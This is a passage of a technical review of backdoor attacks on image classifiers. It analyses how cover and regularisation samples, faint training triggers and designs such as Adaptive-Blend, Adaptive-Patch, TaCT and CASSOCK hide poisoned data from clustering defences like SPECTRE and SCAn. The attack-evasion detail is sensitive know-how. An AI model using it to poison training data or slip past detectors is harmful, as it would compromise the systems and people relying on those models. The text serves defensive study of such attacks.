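*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, uses the name "Laundry" for any attack that combines payload samples with correctly labelled triggered images, and traces the practice to Tang and colleagues. The definition allows these images to come from any class, so it includes both TaCT and Qi and colleagues' attacks. The name is a convenient way to indicate that an attack uses such images, but it doesn't specify what the backdoor does. As the table shows, the cover ratio doesn't specify this either. For the input-aware attack and WaNet, the ratio counts images with wrong triggers.

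| Attack | What the trigger needs in order to work | Cover ratio | Does the attacker control training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaCT on GTSRB | An image from the source class | 0.33 | No |
| Adaptive-Blend | Nothing the model can learn as a rule | 0.50 | No |
| Adaptive-Patch | Nothing the model can learn as a rule | 0.67 | No |
| Input-aware attack | The image for which the generator made it | 0.50 | Yes |
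| WaNet | The exact warp | 0.67 | Yes, in the paper |
| Horizontal class backdoor | A feature such as rain or a smile | 0.50 | Optional |
| ReVeil, five to one | Deletion of the camouflage | 0.83 | No |

### Clean-label poison

A triggered image with a correct label can support the backdoor instead of limiting it. In the clean-label attacks described earlier, the correctly labelled triggered images come from the target class and are the samples that implant the backdoor.

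A target-class image that carries the trigger supports the backdoor only weakly if it is otherwise ordinary. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, added a trigger to images of one CIFAR-10 class at a time and left them otherwise unchanged. Even with 1,250 such images, a quarter of the class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. When they first distorted the images slightly to make them hard to classify by their content, 75 images were enough to exceed 50% for half of the classes. Given these results, the 15 or so target-class images among Adaptive-Blend's regularisation samples probably make little difference.

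A single attack can use both kinds of correctly labelled image. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack that takes the payload from the target class and the camouflage from other classes, so no label in the training set is false. The attacker prepares the images on substitute models and does not control the victim's training. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate before deletion was 35.1% with half as many camouflage as payload samples, and 12.7% with three times as many. In the second case, deleting some of the camouflage raised the success rate to 87.9% and lowered clean accuracy by about ten percentage points.

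The size of that jump is puzzling. The attacker deletes only 250 camouflage samples, out of about 1,500 if the paper's percentages refer to the whole training set. That leaves two and a half camouflage samples per payload sample, yet a model trained with two per payload sample had a success rate of 21.8%. The unlearning method may be partly responsible, because it increases the model's loss on the deleted samples instead of leaving them out. But Zhao and colleagues report a similar jump, from 8.9% to 89.0%, with a method that retrains the affected part of the model, and this explanation does not apply to that method.

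### When defenders use the same images

Defenders also train on triggered images with correct labels. Ma and colleagues describe how Neural Cleanse and some similar defences reconstruct the trigger and then make the model unlearn it. For the unlearning step, the defender can add the reconstructed trigger to ordinary images, keep their labels and train the model further. Zhang and colleagues write that some defences generate "mitigation instances" from the infected model, and they call the correctly labelled images in their own attack mitigation samples. A stop sign with a yellow sticker and the label "stop sign" could come from either an attack or a defence, and the image and label alone wouldn't show which.

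TaCT's cover samples leave out the source class, because the attacker wants the trigger to keep working there. But a defender who doesn't know the source class has to include every class, because using only a few could miss the source class and leave the backdoor intact.

The more important difference is that cover samples leave the payload samples in the training data and only limit or outweigh their effect. A low attack success rate therefore does not prove that a model has been cured. In one of Alam and colleagues' experiments on Tiny ImageNet, camouflage reduced the rate from 99.8% to 1.4%, but it returned to 99.1% once the camouflage was removed. After a real cure, the rate would stay low even if someone retrained the model without the added images.

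Defenders can also use machine unlearning, according to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), by deleting the payload instead of the camouflage, but they have to find the payload first. In *Potion*, Schoepf (2024) studied defenders who had identified only part of the poisoned data. Retraining from scratch without the identified part healed 40.7% of the poison, because the new model learned the trigger from the poisoned samples that remained. Schoepf's unlearning method healed 93.7%.

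The reconstructed trigger also has to be close enough to the real one. WaNet's noise mode adds correctly labeled samples whose triggers resemble the real one but don't match it, and these made the model respond more selectively to the exact trigger. A defender who trains on a poor reconstruction while payload samples remain in the data could accidentally produce the same effect.

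## Using triggers of different strength in training and at test time

Triggered images with correct labels, called cover samples, can make an attack harder to notice, but they also make it less likely to work, because each one trains the model to ignore the trigger. For attacks with a source class, *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* reports that success on that class gradually dropped as the attacker added cover samples. Cover samples conflict more directly with payload samples in Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, because both kinds come from the same classes. These two attacks and the source-specific attack CASSOCK all vary the trigger's visibility, which is intended to recover the lost success.

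### What regularisation samples should cost

As explained earlier, a model that cannot tell which triggered images of a class have the target label does best to give all of them a target probability equal to the share that have it. Here that share is 1 − η, or 0.5 for Adaptive-Blend and 1/3 for Adaptive-Patch. The slope of the average cross-entropy loss shows why. At a target probability of q, the slope is

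−(1 − η)/q + η/(1 − q),

which is zero when q = 1 − η, negative below that value and positive above it. A more confident model would therefore pay for it: at η = 0.5, a model that gave the target class a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of 2.31, compared with 0.69 for one that gave it 0.5.

This calculation is only an illustration and doesn't prove how real networks behave. It gives a probability, whereas the attack success rate is the share of triggered images classified as the target label. Real networks can also memorise their training images instead of splitting the probability between the two labels.

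However, memorisation happens to produce a similar number. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) changed some CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. In one experiment, where the network had to tell animals from objects, they labelled 30% of the cats as objects. The network then classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, with little effect on other animals.

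Nakkiran and Bansal also relabelled between 0 and 100% of one class's images as another class. The share of test images that the network misclassified stayed close to the share of changed labels, whereas a model that always chose the more likely label would have switched abruptly at 50%. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) likewise argues that such a network's predictions have the same distribution as the noisy labels. Cross-entropy cannot be the whole explanation, because Nakkiran and Bansal saw the same pattern in decision trees, which don't use it.

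The pattern disappeared with early stopping, and the conjecture covers only groups of images that the network can learn to recognise. Images with the trigger may not be such a group when there are only 300 of them among 50,000 and the trigger is faint. Adaptive-Blend's success rate of 52.1% with a single trigger strength is close to 1 − η, but part of that agreement may be luck, because the same trigger reached only 89.0%, not 100%, without any regularisation samples.

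### Weak triggers in training, the full trigger at test time

To restore the attack's success rate, Qi and colleagues use weaker and more varied triggers during training, on both payload and regularisation samples. The attacker uses the full trigger only at test time.

Adaptive-Blend's trigger is a picture of Hello Kitty laid over the whole photograph. At test time, the mask value κ in the stamping formula is 0.2 at every pixel. For training, the attacker cuts the picture into 16 pieces, applies a random eight of them to each image and lowers κ to 0.15. The test trigger is therefore about 2.7 times as strong in total as the training trigger. The attacker can choose the eight pieces in 12,870 ways, so few training images carry exactly the same pattern.

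Adaptive-Patch uses four small patches. Each triggered training image gets one of them, at 20% to 50% opacity. Test images get two, both fully opaque.

Qi and colleagues reason that a test image with the full trigger has stronger backdoor features than any regularisation sample, and can therefore overcome the effect of those samples. The calculation above suggests that even a slightly stronger trigger could make the model predict the target class. With softmax, the difference between two classes' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The target and the correct class therefore have equal scores when η = 0.5, and the target's score is lower by only ln 2, or about 0.7, when η = 2/3. For comparison, the scores differ by 4.6 when a model gives one of two classes a probability of 99%.

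The argument depends on a stronger trigger raising the target's score, and there is good evidence that it does. Chen and colleagues, whom Qi and colleagues credit with the idea of unequal triggers, used weak triggers in training so that people would not notice them. They did not use cover samples. After they blended a random pattern into 577 training images at 10% opacity, the attack success rate was 28% at 10% opacity at test time, 86% at 20% and nearly 100% at 50%.

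But the model has to learn the weak trigger first. In another of their experiments, 57 training images had glasses at 20% opacity, and the glasses were fully opaque at test time. Large purple sunglasses worked more than 90% of the time, while large black-framed glasses worked only 7% of the time. They suggest the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

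Qi and colleagues also varied the test-time trigger in Adaptive-Patch. The attack's success rate was 97.5% with two opaque patches and 59.7% with the same two at opacities of 50% and 70%. With one patch alone it was 25.6%, even though that patch was apparently fully opaque and so stronger than in training. Showing two patches may therefore matter more than making each one more visible.

### How much success comes back

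The table compares the two adaptive attacks with attacks that use the same trigger throughout and no regularisation samples. All the models are ResNet-20s. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Kind of trigger | Success without regularisation samples | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blended picture | 89.0% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 99.9% | 97.5% |
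| GTSRB | Blended picture | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| GTSRB | Patch | 99.5% | 63.1% |
| Imagenette | Blended picture | 93.1% | 60.8% |
| Imagenette | Patch | 98.3% | 85.7% |

On CIFAR-10, changing the trigger between training and test time recovers about two thirds of the attack success that Adaptive-Blend loses to regularisation samples. Adaptive-Patch loses almost none on that dataset. The patch comparisons are not exact because the ordinary attacks used different patches, but the gap was just as small when Qi and colleagues gave an ordinary attack the same four patches as Adaptive-Patch on CIFAR-10 (100.0% against 98.8%).

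The recovery is much less complete in some other settings. Adaptive-Patch reached only 63.1% on GTSRB, even with a larger share of poisoned images than on CIFAR-10. When the victim trained a different architecture on CIFAR-10, it reached 96.4% with MobileNet-V2 but only 63.6% with VGG-16. An attacker who only supplies data may not know which architecture the victim will use.

The adaptive attacks also need enough payload samples. With 50 instead of 150, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 18.1% of the time, while the ordinary blended trigger still succeeded 69.7% of the time. This fits the result with the black-framed glasses, since a model that has barely learned a weak trigger may not respond to a strong one either.

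It is unclear which part of the design makes the attack succeed. The experiment that produced the 52.1% made the triggers both stronger and uniform, so it cannot separate the effect of weakness from that of variety. On Imagenette, the training patches were fully opaque, so a difference in opacity cannot explain any of the success there. Qi and colleagues did not try training with regularisation samples and the ordinary trigger, then using a still stronger trigger at test time. That would show whether the training trigger has to be weak or only weaker than the test-time trigger.

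### Faint payload and opaque cover in CASSOCK

The same remedy could backfire in a source-specific attack. If the trigger is stronger at test time than on any cover sample, it might also overcome the cover samples' effect and work on images from classes the attacker wants to leave alone.

CASSOCK, an attack by Wang and colleagues, avoids this by weakening the trigger only on the payload, the source-class images given the target label. Images from the other classes, except the target, carry the same trigger at full opacity and keep their correct labels. At test time, the attacker uses the full-opacity trigger. This version requires no control over training.

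The earlier scoring example shows how this could help. An image's true class has 10 points, and the target needs more than that to win. Suppose the opaque trigger adds 7 points to the target and the faint one adds 3. To fit the faint payload samples, the model has to add more than 7 points to the target for source-class features, say 8.

| Image | Target's score | Classified as |
|---|---|---|
| Source class, no trigger | 8 | Source class |
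| Source class, faint trigger (payload) | 11 | Target |
| Source class, opaque trigger (attack) | 15 | Target |
| Other class, opaque trigger (cover) | 7 | Its own class |

If the payload also carried the opaque trigger, the model would need only 4 points for source-class features to fit it, and the attack would score 11 instead of 15 at test time. The faint trigger in the payload makes the model give source-class features more weight, which leaves a wider margin when the attacker uses the opaque trigger.

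However, the score of a clean source image also rises from 4 to 8, which is closer to the threshold, so the model would probably mistake more source-class images for the target even without the trigger. Wang and colleagues report only overall clean accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 was 86.4% for CASSOCK and 86.9% for the same-trigger attack. With ten classes, a drop of five percentage points in the source class alone would produce that difference.

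### A trigger made from target-class features

In Wang and colleagues' second version of CASSOCK, the trigger consists of features of the target class. They take ten clean images that a model confidently assigns to the target class, search for the small regions that are enough for the model to recognise the class, and combine these regions with other images. If the target class were "horse", the trigger would consist of the parts of horse pictures that the model relies on most. For CIFAR-10, a person would not easily recognise these parts.

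This trigger has the same strength on payload and cover samples, which makes the task harder because the model must classify a dog with horse features as a dog but an aeroplane with the same features as a horse. The attacker therefore also adds a term to the training loss, which requires control over training. As written, the term is a sum of ordinary classification losses on some clean source images, clean target images and payload samples, so it gives those images more weight, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a way to pull images with the same label together and push others apart.

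This version is mainly meant to conceal the attack, since its trigger should look to the model like normal content of the target class. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with CASSOCK, agrees that mixing triggers with ordinary image features defeated earlier defences, but reports that its own method detects the attack.

A combined version uses the target-feature trigger, faint on the payload and opaque on the cover samples, together with the changed loss.

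### CASSOCK's results

The baseline is an ordinary source-specific attack that puts the same small square, at the same opacity, on payload and cover samples. Each figure is an average over six runs with different source and target classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, false triggering | GTSRB, attack success | GTSRB, false triggering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trigger (baseline) | 92.84% | 13.7% | 93.44% | 15.1% |
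| Faint payload, opaque cover | 95.28% | 1.5% | 95.92% | 2.3% |
| Target-class features | 93.46% | 2.7% | 94.58% | 3.5% |
| Combined | 96.33% | 1.7% | 96.21% | 1.9% |

The main benefit of the faint payload is that it reduces false triggering. On CIFAR-10, the version that used it had almost 90% less false triggering, while its attack success rate was only 2.4 percentage points higher.

The baseline is weak, however. Tang and colleagues' TaCT also uses the same trigger on payload and cover samples, and its misclassification rate outside the source class was only 4.7% on GTSRB, with an attack success rate of 98%. CASSOCK's 2.3% is a much smaller improvement on 4.7% than on 15.1%, although the two experiments are not directly comparable because they used different triggers and numbers of poisoned images.

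In face recognition, the attacker wanted one person to be identified as Colin Powell when wearing a pair of sunglasses. Wang and colleagues compared the attacks at the same false-trigger rate, 0%, which makes this comparison cleaner than the others. The attack success rate was 48.7% when payload and cover samples carried the same trigger and 86.1% when the payload samples carried a faint one. But the test involved a single source person, and the dataset averages just over two photographs per person, so it probably used few different pictures of the source.

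They think the baseline did badly because face recognition is complex, which makes it hard for the model to learn opposite responses to the same glasses. Their CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation, since a larger network had slightly higher attack success and less false triggering with every version of the attack, including the baseline. But neither result tests the explanation directly.

The faint-and-opaque design also worked with three other kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, including reflections and slight warping. Success rates were between 91% and 95%, and false-trigger rates were between 3% and 6%. There were no same-strength versions of these attacks for comparison, so we can't tell how much the difference in strength contributed.

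### Opposite uses of correctly labelled images

The two schemes agree about the payload and disagree about the correctly labelled images.

| | Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch | CASSOCK with faint payload |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger on payload samples | Weak | Faint |
| Trigger on correctly labelled samples | Weak | Opaque |
| Trigger at test time | Full | Opaque |
| Where the attacker wants it to work | Every class | Source class only |

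The designs differ because the attacks have different goals. Qi and colleagues want the full trigger to work on every class, so no training image should pair the full trigger with its correct label. CASSOCK's attacker wants the opaque trigger to fail on most classes, so the cover samples pair the opaque trigger with correct labels. If this reasoning is right, swapping the two designs should harm both attacks. Full-strength regularisation samples would train the model to ignore the trigger that Adaptive-Blend uses at test time, and faint cover samples would not train CASSOCK's model to ignore an opaque trigger on a person from a class where it should fail.

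Qi and colleagues came close to testing half of this when they put Adaptive-Patch's weak patches on both the payload and the cover samples of TaCT. With 150 payload samples, the attack success rate rose from 95.1% to 100%. They did not report the false-trigger rate, which should get worse.

Wang and colleagues did not test faint triggers on both payload and cover samples, or opaque triggers on payload samples with faint ones on cover samples. Their results therefore show that the whole design beats their baseline, but not that it matters which samples get the faint trigger. The table's comparison of the target-feature version with the baseline also mixes the effect of the trigger with that of an extra loss term. The baseline never had that term, and removing it from the target-feature version made the results worse on all three measures.

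A model could also fit all of CASSOCK's triggered training images by assigning an image to the target class if its trigger is faint and ignoring the trigger if it is opaque. This simpler rule would not depend on whether the image came from the source class. An attack with the opaque trigger would fail under this rule, so a 95% success rate with that trigger would show that the model had learned a different rule.

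Wang and colleagues write that the attacker uses the opaque trigger at test time. But they call their test images "poisoned samples" and "cover samples", and in their description of the attack, poisoned samples carry the faint trigger. If they measured success with faint triggers and false triggering with opaque ones, a model that only distinguished the two triggers would have scored just as well.

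Putting the faint trigger on images from non-source classes would help settle this, because a model following the simpler rule would classify them as the target class. The result would also matter in practice, because an employee wearing a paler version of the attacker's glasses might set off a backdoor that the original pair would not.

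## Latent separability and how far cover samples reduce it

Qi and colleagues designed Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch mainly to hide payload samples from a victim who searches the training data. The victim trains a model on the poisoned dataset, computes the latent representation of every training image, and examines each class separately. Payload samples carry the target label, so they are grouped with the target class's genuine members. If the two groups form separate clusters, while every other class forms only one, the victim can tell which class to clean and which images to delete.

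Latent separability seemed almost universal before the adaptive attacks. Qi and colleagues plotted the latent representations of samples from nine earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, including TaCT and WaNet, and saw poisoned and clean samples form separate clusters in all nine.

### The silhouette score

To put a number on the separation, they use the silhouette score. For a single sample it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

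where a is the sample's average distance to the other members of its own group and b is its average distance to the members of the other group. The score for the target class is the average over its samples. Whoever computes it has to know already which samples are payload, so the score measures how visible an attack is and cannot serve as a defence.

Suppose each latent vector is a single number, and the target class has two payload samples and three clean samples at 0, 2 and 4. The table shows the scores for three positions of the payload samples.

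| Payload samples at | Scores of the clean samples | Scores of the payload samples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 11 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 5 and 7 | 0.50, 0.50, −0.33 | 0.33, 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.33, −0.50, −0.33 | −0.17, −0.17 | −0.30 |

For example, when the payload is at 5 and 7, the clean sample at 4 is on average 3 away from the other clean samples and 2 from the payload, so its score is (2 − 3)/3, or −0.33.

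Qi and colleagues write that the score runs from 0 to 1, but their formula can give values as low as −1, as the last row shows. In the middle row, the average score is only 0.32, yet a cut at 4.5 separates the two groups perfectly. A low score means the groups are close together relative to their spread, but a defender may still be able to separate them.

The score also reflects the clean samples more than the payload samples. In a target class with 5,000 clean images and 150 payload samples, the clean images make up 97% of the samples averaged.

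### Why payload samples form a cluster

Qi and colleagues propose two causes, as complementary intuitions that they do not try to prove. One is a dominant trigger signal. A cat with a trigger still looks like a cat, so the trigger has to add something to the latent vector that outweighs the cat features for the image to be classified as an aeroplane. The resulting vector has cat features and a large trigger component, whereas a clean aeroplane's vector has aeroplane features and no trigger component. The two therefore lie in different parts of the latent space, even though the final layer gives them the same label.

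The other cause is that the model may learn "trigger means aeroplane" as a separate shortcut rule that ignores the rest of the picture. The final layer only has to give "aeroplane" the highest score for both payload samples and clean aeroplanes, so nothing in training pulls the latent representations of the payload samples towards those of the clean aeroplanes.

A plot by Tang and colleagues gives some support to the second idea. In a GTSRB model backdoored without cover samples, payload samples from two different source classes largely overlapped but stayed apart from clean images of the target class. If the trigger had only added to the ordinary features, the two source classes should have stayed distinct. However, the plot had only two dimensions, which may have hidden a difference.

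Cover samples should work against both causes, because a model can fit them only if the trigger does not always determine its prediction and the model combines the trigger with something else in the image.

How well the payload is hidden probably depends on what the model relies on besides the trigger. In TaCT, this is the source class. All payload samples share the trigger and the source-class features, so they can still form their own cluster, such as stop signs with stickers among the speed-limit signs. In Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, the labels are random and the payload comes from every class, so the model has to rely on incidental details that differ from picture to picture. The payload samples have little in common except the trigger, which also varies because each training image gets only part of it.

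### Four defences that look for clusters

Four well-known defences use latent separability to clean a dataset. Each deletes the images it flags as suspicious, and the victim then trains a new model on the rest.

Activation Clustering compresses the vectors of each class to ten dimensions and splits them into two groups around two centres. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, it deleted a group if it made up less than 35% of the class.

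Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the vectors of a class vary most and deletes the images that lie furthest out along it. This works if the payload causes most of that variation, but clean images also vary, and a small payload may not stand out.

SPECTRE is meant to fix this problem. It estimates how the clean images vary, using statistics that a few outliers hardly affect, and rescales the vectors so that clean images vary equally in all directions. A payload then stands out if it differs from the clean images in a direction where they originally varied little. SPECTRE deletes images only from the class that looks most suspicious, whereas Spectral Signatures deletes some from every class.

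SCAn, which Tang and colleagues developed to catch TaCT, compares classes with each other. It treats each latent vector as a sum,

r = μ + ε,

where μ is the identity of the class and ε is the variation within it. In face recognition, μ would represent the person and ε the pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes that ε has the same distribution in every class and estimates its covariance S from a small set of clean images. For each class, it then asks how much better two identities fit than one:

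J = Σ (r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ) − Σ (r − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μⱼ),

where μⱼ is the identity of the subgroup to which SCAn assigns the image. In the one-dimensional example with the payload at 5 and 7, the squared distances from the common mean of 3.6 add up to 29.2. The squared distances from the separate means, 2 and 6, add up to only 10. J is the difference, 19.2, divided by the variance.

Splitting any class in two improves the fit somewhat, so a positive J alone does not show that the class is poisoned. SCAn flags a class if its J is far from the median of all classes. Tang and colleagues set the cut-off at e², or about 7.4 scaled deviations. Qi and colleagues use a lower cut-off of e, or about 2.7, which makes the test more sensitive.

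Qi and colleagues helped the defences in two other ways. They let Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE remove one and a half times as many samples as there were payload samples, although a real victim would not know how many payload samples there were. They trained models with and without data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts the images, and reported whichever result was better for the defence.

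### The dispute over TaCT

Tang and colleagues concluded that TaCT makes payload and clean samples nearly indistinguishable to existing methods. They plotted samples from the target class of GTSRB models along the two directions of greatest variation. The points formed two separate clouds without cover samples, but the clouds overlapped with TaCT. Against TaCT, Activation Clustering set to catch 95% of the infected classes also flagged 77.5% of the clean classes on GTSRB and 21.1% on CIFAR-10. At the same setting, it flagged no clean classes against source-agnostic attacks.

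Qi and colleagues disagreed. On CIFAR-10, with 150 payload and 150 cover samples, they still saw a clear separation (silhouette score 0.29) when they trained the model with data augmentation. SCAn and SPECTRE each removed every payload sample. After retraining, the attack success rate fell from 96.5% to 0.5% with SCAn and 1.7% with SPECTRE.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in the latent vectors, which have 64 numbers each even in the small network used in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Groups that are separate in the full latent space can therefore overlap in the plot. Tang and colleagues knew that a better analysis could separate the samples, because SCAn did so in their own experiments. It detected 95% of the infected classes while flagging only 0.15% of the clean ones on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10.

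The CIFAR-10 experiment also confirms that simpler methods work poorly against TaCT. Spectral Signatures removed 62.9% of the payload, but the attack success rate was still 96.4%. Activation Clustering removed 33.1% on average over three runs, and the success rate after retraining was 65.2%. This is about what one would expect if it had removed everything in one run and nothing in the other two.

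On GTSRB, Qi and colleagues' own results are closer to the original claim. Activation Clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE removed none of TaCT's payload. Spectral Signatures removed 97.5% of it, but also removed 17.8% of the clean images. So TaCT sometimes hides its payload, but not reliably.

### The main CIFAR-10 experiment

Qi and colleagues compared their two attacks with six earlier ones. Each attack added 150 payload samples to CIFAR-10, and each figure below is an average over three runs. The ISSBA attack hides a different, barely visible pattern in every image. The middle columns give the elimination rate, the share of payload samples that a defence removed. The last column gives the attack success rate of a model retrained after SPECTRE cleaned the data.

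| Attack | Silhouette score | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 0.8% |
| Input-aware | 0.44 | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 1.6% |
| ISSBA | 0.39 | 63.5% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 1.0% |
| TaCT | 0.29 | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.7% |
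| Blended picture | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.11 | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.09 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

The most convincing evidence comes from SPECTRE, which caught at least 96% of the payload in every earlier attack and almost none in the two adaptive ones. Activation Clustering and SCAn scored zero against Adaptive-Blend, but this is much weaker evidence because both also scored zero against the ordinary blended-picture attack, which used no regularisation samples.

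The payload may have been detectable within the target class even though SPECTRE missed it. With 150 payload samples, SPECTRE deleted 225 images from a single class. Deleting that many at random from the target class would have caught about 4% of the payload. SPECTRE caught exactly 0.0% of the Adaptive-Patch payload over three runs, which suggests that it kept choosing the wrong class. A defender with another reason to suspect the target class might do better. Spectral Signatures, which deletes 225 images from every class, caught 10% to 13% of the adaptive payloads, two to three times as many as random deletion would.

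An ordinary attack with the same four patches is a fairer comparison for Adaptive-Patch than the BadNets row. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of that attack's payload and SCAn removed 92.0%, so using several patches was not enough to hide the payload.

Qi and colleagues also added regularisation samples to M-Way, an existing attack that spreads its trigger over several independent pixels. SPECTRE's elimination rate fell from 64.0% to 10.0% and SCAn's from 55.3% to 0%. Before any defence, the regularisation samples lowered the attack success rate from 87.7% to 73.8%. After SPECTRE, however, the attack succeeded 62.5% of the time with the regularisation samples and 2.4% without them.

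Another objection is that Adaptive-Blend uses 300 triggered images in total, while all the earlier attacks except TaCT used only 150. But the ordinary blended attack did no better with 300 payload samples, and SPECTRE removed 98.7% of them.

### Regularisation samples and varied triggers

Adaptive-Blend combines regularisation samples with training triggers that are weaker and more varied than the one used in the attack. Qi and colleagues removed each part in turn and also tested an ordinary blended attack, which has neither.

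| Regularisation samples | Weakened, varied triggers | Attack success | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| No | Yes | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Yes | No | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Regularisation samples hide the payload more than varied triggers do. On their own, they cut the elimination rate by 68 percentage points, compared with 29 for varied triggers. Adding varied triggers hides the payload further and restores much of the attack success lost to regularisation samples.

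These are averages over three runs, and the result of any one run can depend heavily on which class SPECTRE chooses. The 28.0% could come from one run in which SPECTRE found most of the payload and two in which it found none. The 67.3% is unlikely to include a complete failure, because a single model with its backdoor intact would have raised the average success rate after retraining to around 30% or more, and it was 9.1%.

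The experiment mentioned earlier that put Adaptive-Patch's weak patches into TaCT used 150 payload samples and two cover samples for each, the same ratio as in Adaptive-Patch. SPECTRE removed 99.3% of the payload samples, compared with none in Adaptive-Patch itself. The two attacks differ in where the triggered images come from and in whether the labels follow a rule. The result fits the idea that payload samples from the same source class can still form a cluster, even if each carries a different weak trigger. It also means that a high cover ratio does not hide the payload by itself.

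### Limits on other datasets and networks

The advantage of the adaptive attacks is much less clear on GTSRB. These are Qi and colleagues' elimination rates there:

| Attack | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100.0% | 97.7% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 74.4% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Blended picture | 70.9% | 84.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
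| Adaptive-Blend | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Input-aware | 96.2% | 75.9% | 84.8% | 0.0% |
| TaCT | 97.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

SPECTRE caught none of Adaptive-Blend's payload, but it also caught none in three of the four earlier attacks, so this result is not evidence about regularisation samples. With 43 classes of very different sizes, SPECTRE may have picked the wrong class. Activation Clustering's results are better evidence, because it caught 84.8% of the ordinary blended attack's payload and none of Adaptive-Blend's.

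Spectral Signatures removed 74.4% of Adaptive-Patch's payload samples on GTSRB. It also deleted 25.4% of the clean images, because it removes a fixed number of images from each class regardless of class size. In a small class, that number can be most of the images. Some of the payload samples may therefore have been removed because so many images were deleted, not because they were accurately detected.

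On Imagenette, the results look more like those on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE removed all of the payload in ordinary blended and patch attacks and none in the adaptive versions. Activation Clustering and SCAn removed nothing in any of the four cases.

The victim's choice of network also affects how easy the payload is to find. When Qi and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures removed 59.3% of Adaptive-Blend's payload and 53.3% of Adaptive-Patch's, along with about 4% of the clean images. With MobileNet-V2 it removed only 3.3% and 2.7%. Detection did not consistently rise or fall with the length of the latent vector, which has 64 numbers in the original network, 512 in VGG-16 and 1,280 in MobileNet-V2. The payload was easiest to find in VGG-16.

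*LS2*, a paper by Peng, Yang and colleagues on strengthening these defences, also found the attacks less well hidden in a VGG network than in a residual network. SPECTRE reduced Adaptive-Blend's success rate from 70.0% to 21.3% on VGG-19, but only from 71.9% to 71.2% on the residual network. It reduced Adaptive-Patch's success rate from 82.7% to 44.2% on VGG-19 and from 78.8% to 77.2% on the residual network.

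The payload and clean samples do not fully overlap, even on the original network. Qi and colleagues, who knew which images were payload, fitted the flat boundary that best separated the two groups. Both groups lay much closer to this boundary in the adaptive attacks than in ordinary ones, but their distributions still differed. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who only supplies data could remove the difference completely. The attacks also become easier to detect when the attacker uses many more payload samples.

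### SCAn's uneven record

SCAn is the defence with the most contradictory results. In the table, "found" refers to infected classes and "removed" to payload samples.

| Experiment | Attack | Payload, share of training set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, GTSRB | TaCT | 2% | 95% found, with 0.15% false alarms |
| Tang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 2% | 95% found, with no false alarms |
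| Qi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 0.3% | 100% removed |
| Qi and colleagues, GTSRB | TaCT | 0.3% | 0% removed |
| Qi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Blend, Adaptive-Patch | 0.3% | 0% and 0% removed |
| Qi and colleagues, GTSRB | Adaptive-Blend, Adaptive-Patch | 0.3%, 0.5% | 0% and 35.6% removed |
| Peng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Blend, Adaptive-Patch | 0.3% | 11.3% and 6.0% removed |
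| Peng and colleagues, GTSRB | Adaptive-Blend, Adaptive-Patch | 0.4% | 54.0% and 34.0% removed |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the number of payload samples. SCAn worked well in the experiments with 2% payload but inconsistently in those with 0.5% or less. For the ordinary blended attack on CIFAR-10, doubling the payload from 150 to 300 samples raised SCAn's elimination rate from 0% to 94.7%. But the number of payload samples cannot explain all of the disagreement, because SCAn removed all of TaCT's payload on CIFAR-10 and none on GTSRB, although the share of payload was the same.

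Tang and colleagues had tested whether an attacker could get past SCAn by adjusting the trigger. Their program changed the trigger, trained a new model and ran SCAn, repeating this 10,000 times over a month on a machine with two graphics processors, without meaningful progress. That test varied only the trigger pattern and kept TaCT's labels. The adaptive attacks got past SCAn on CIFAR-10 by changing the labelling scheme and using a smaller payload.

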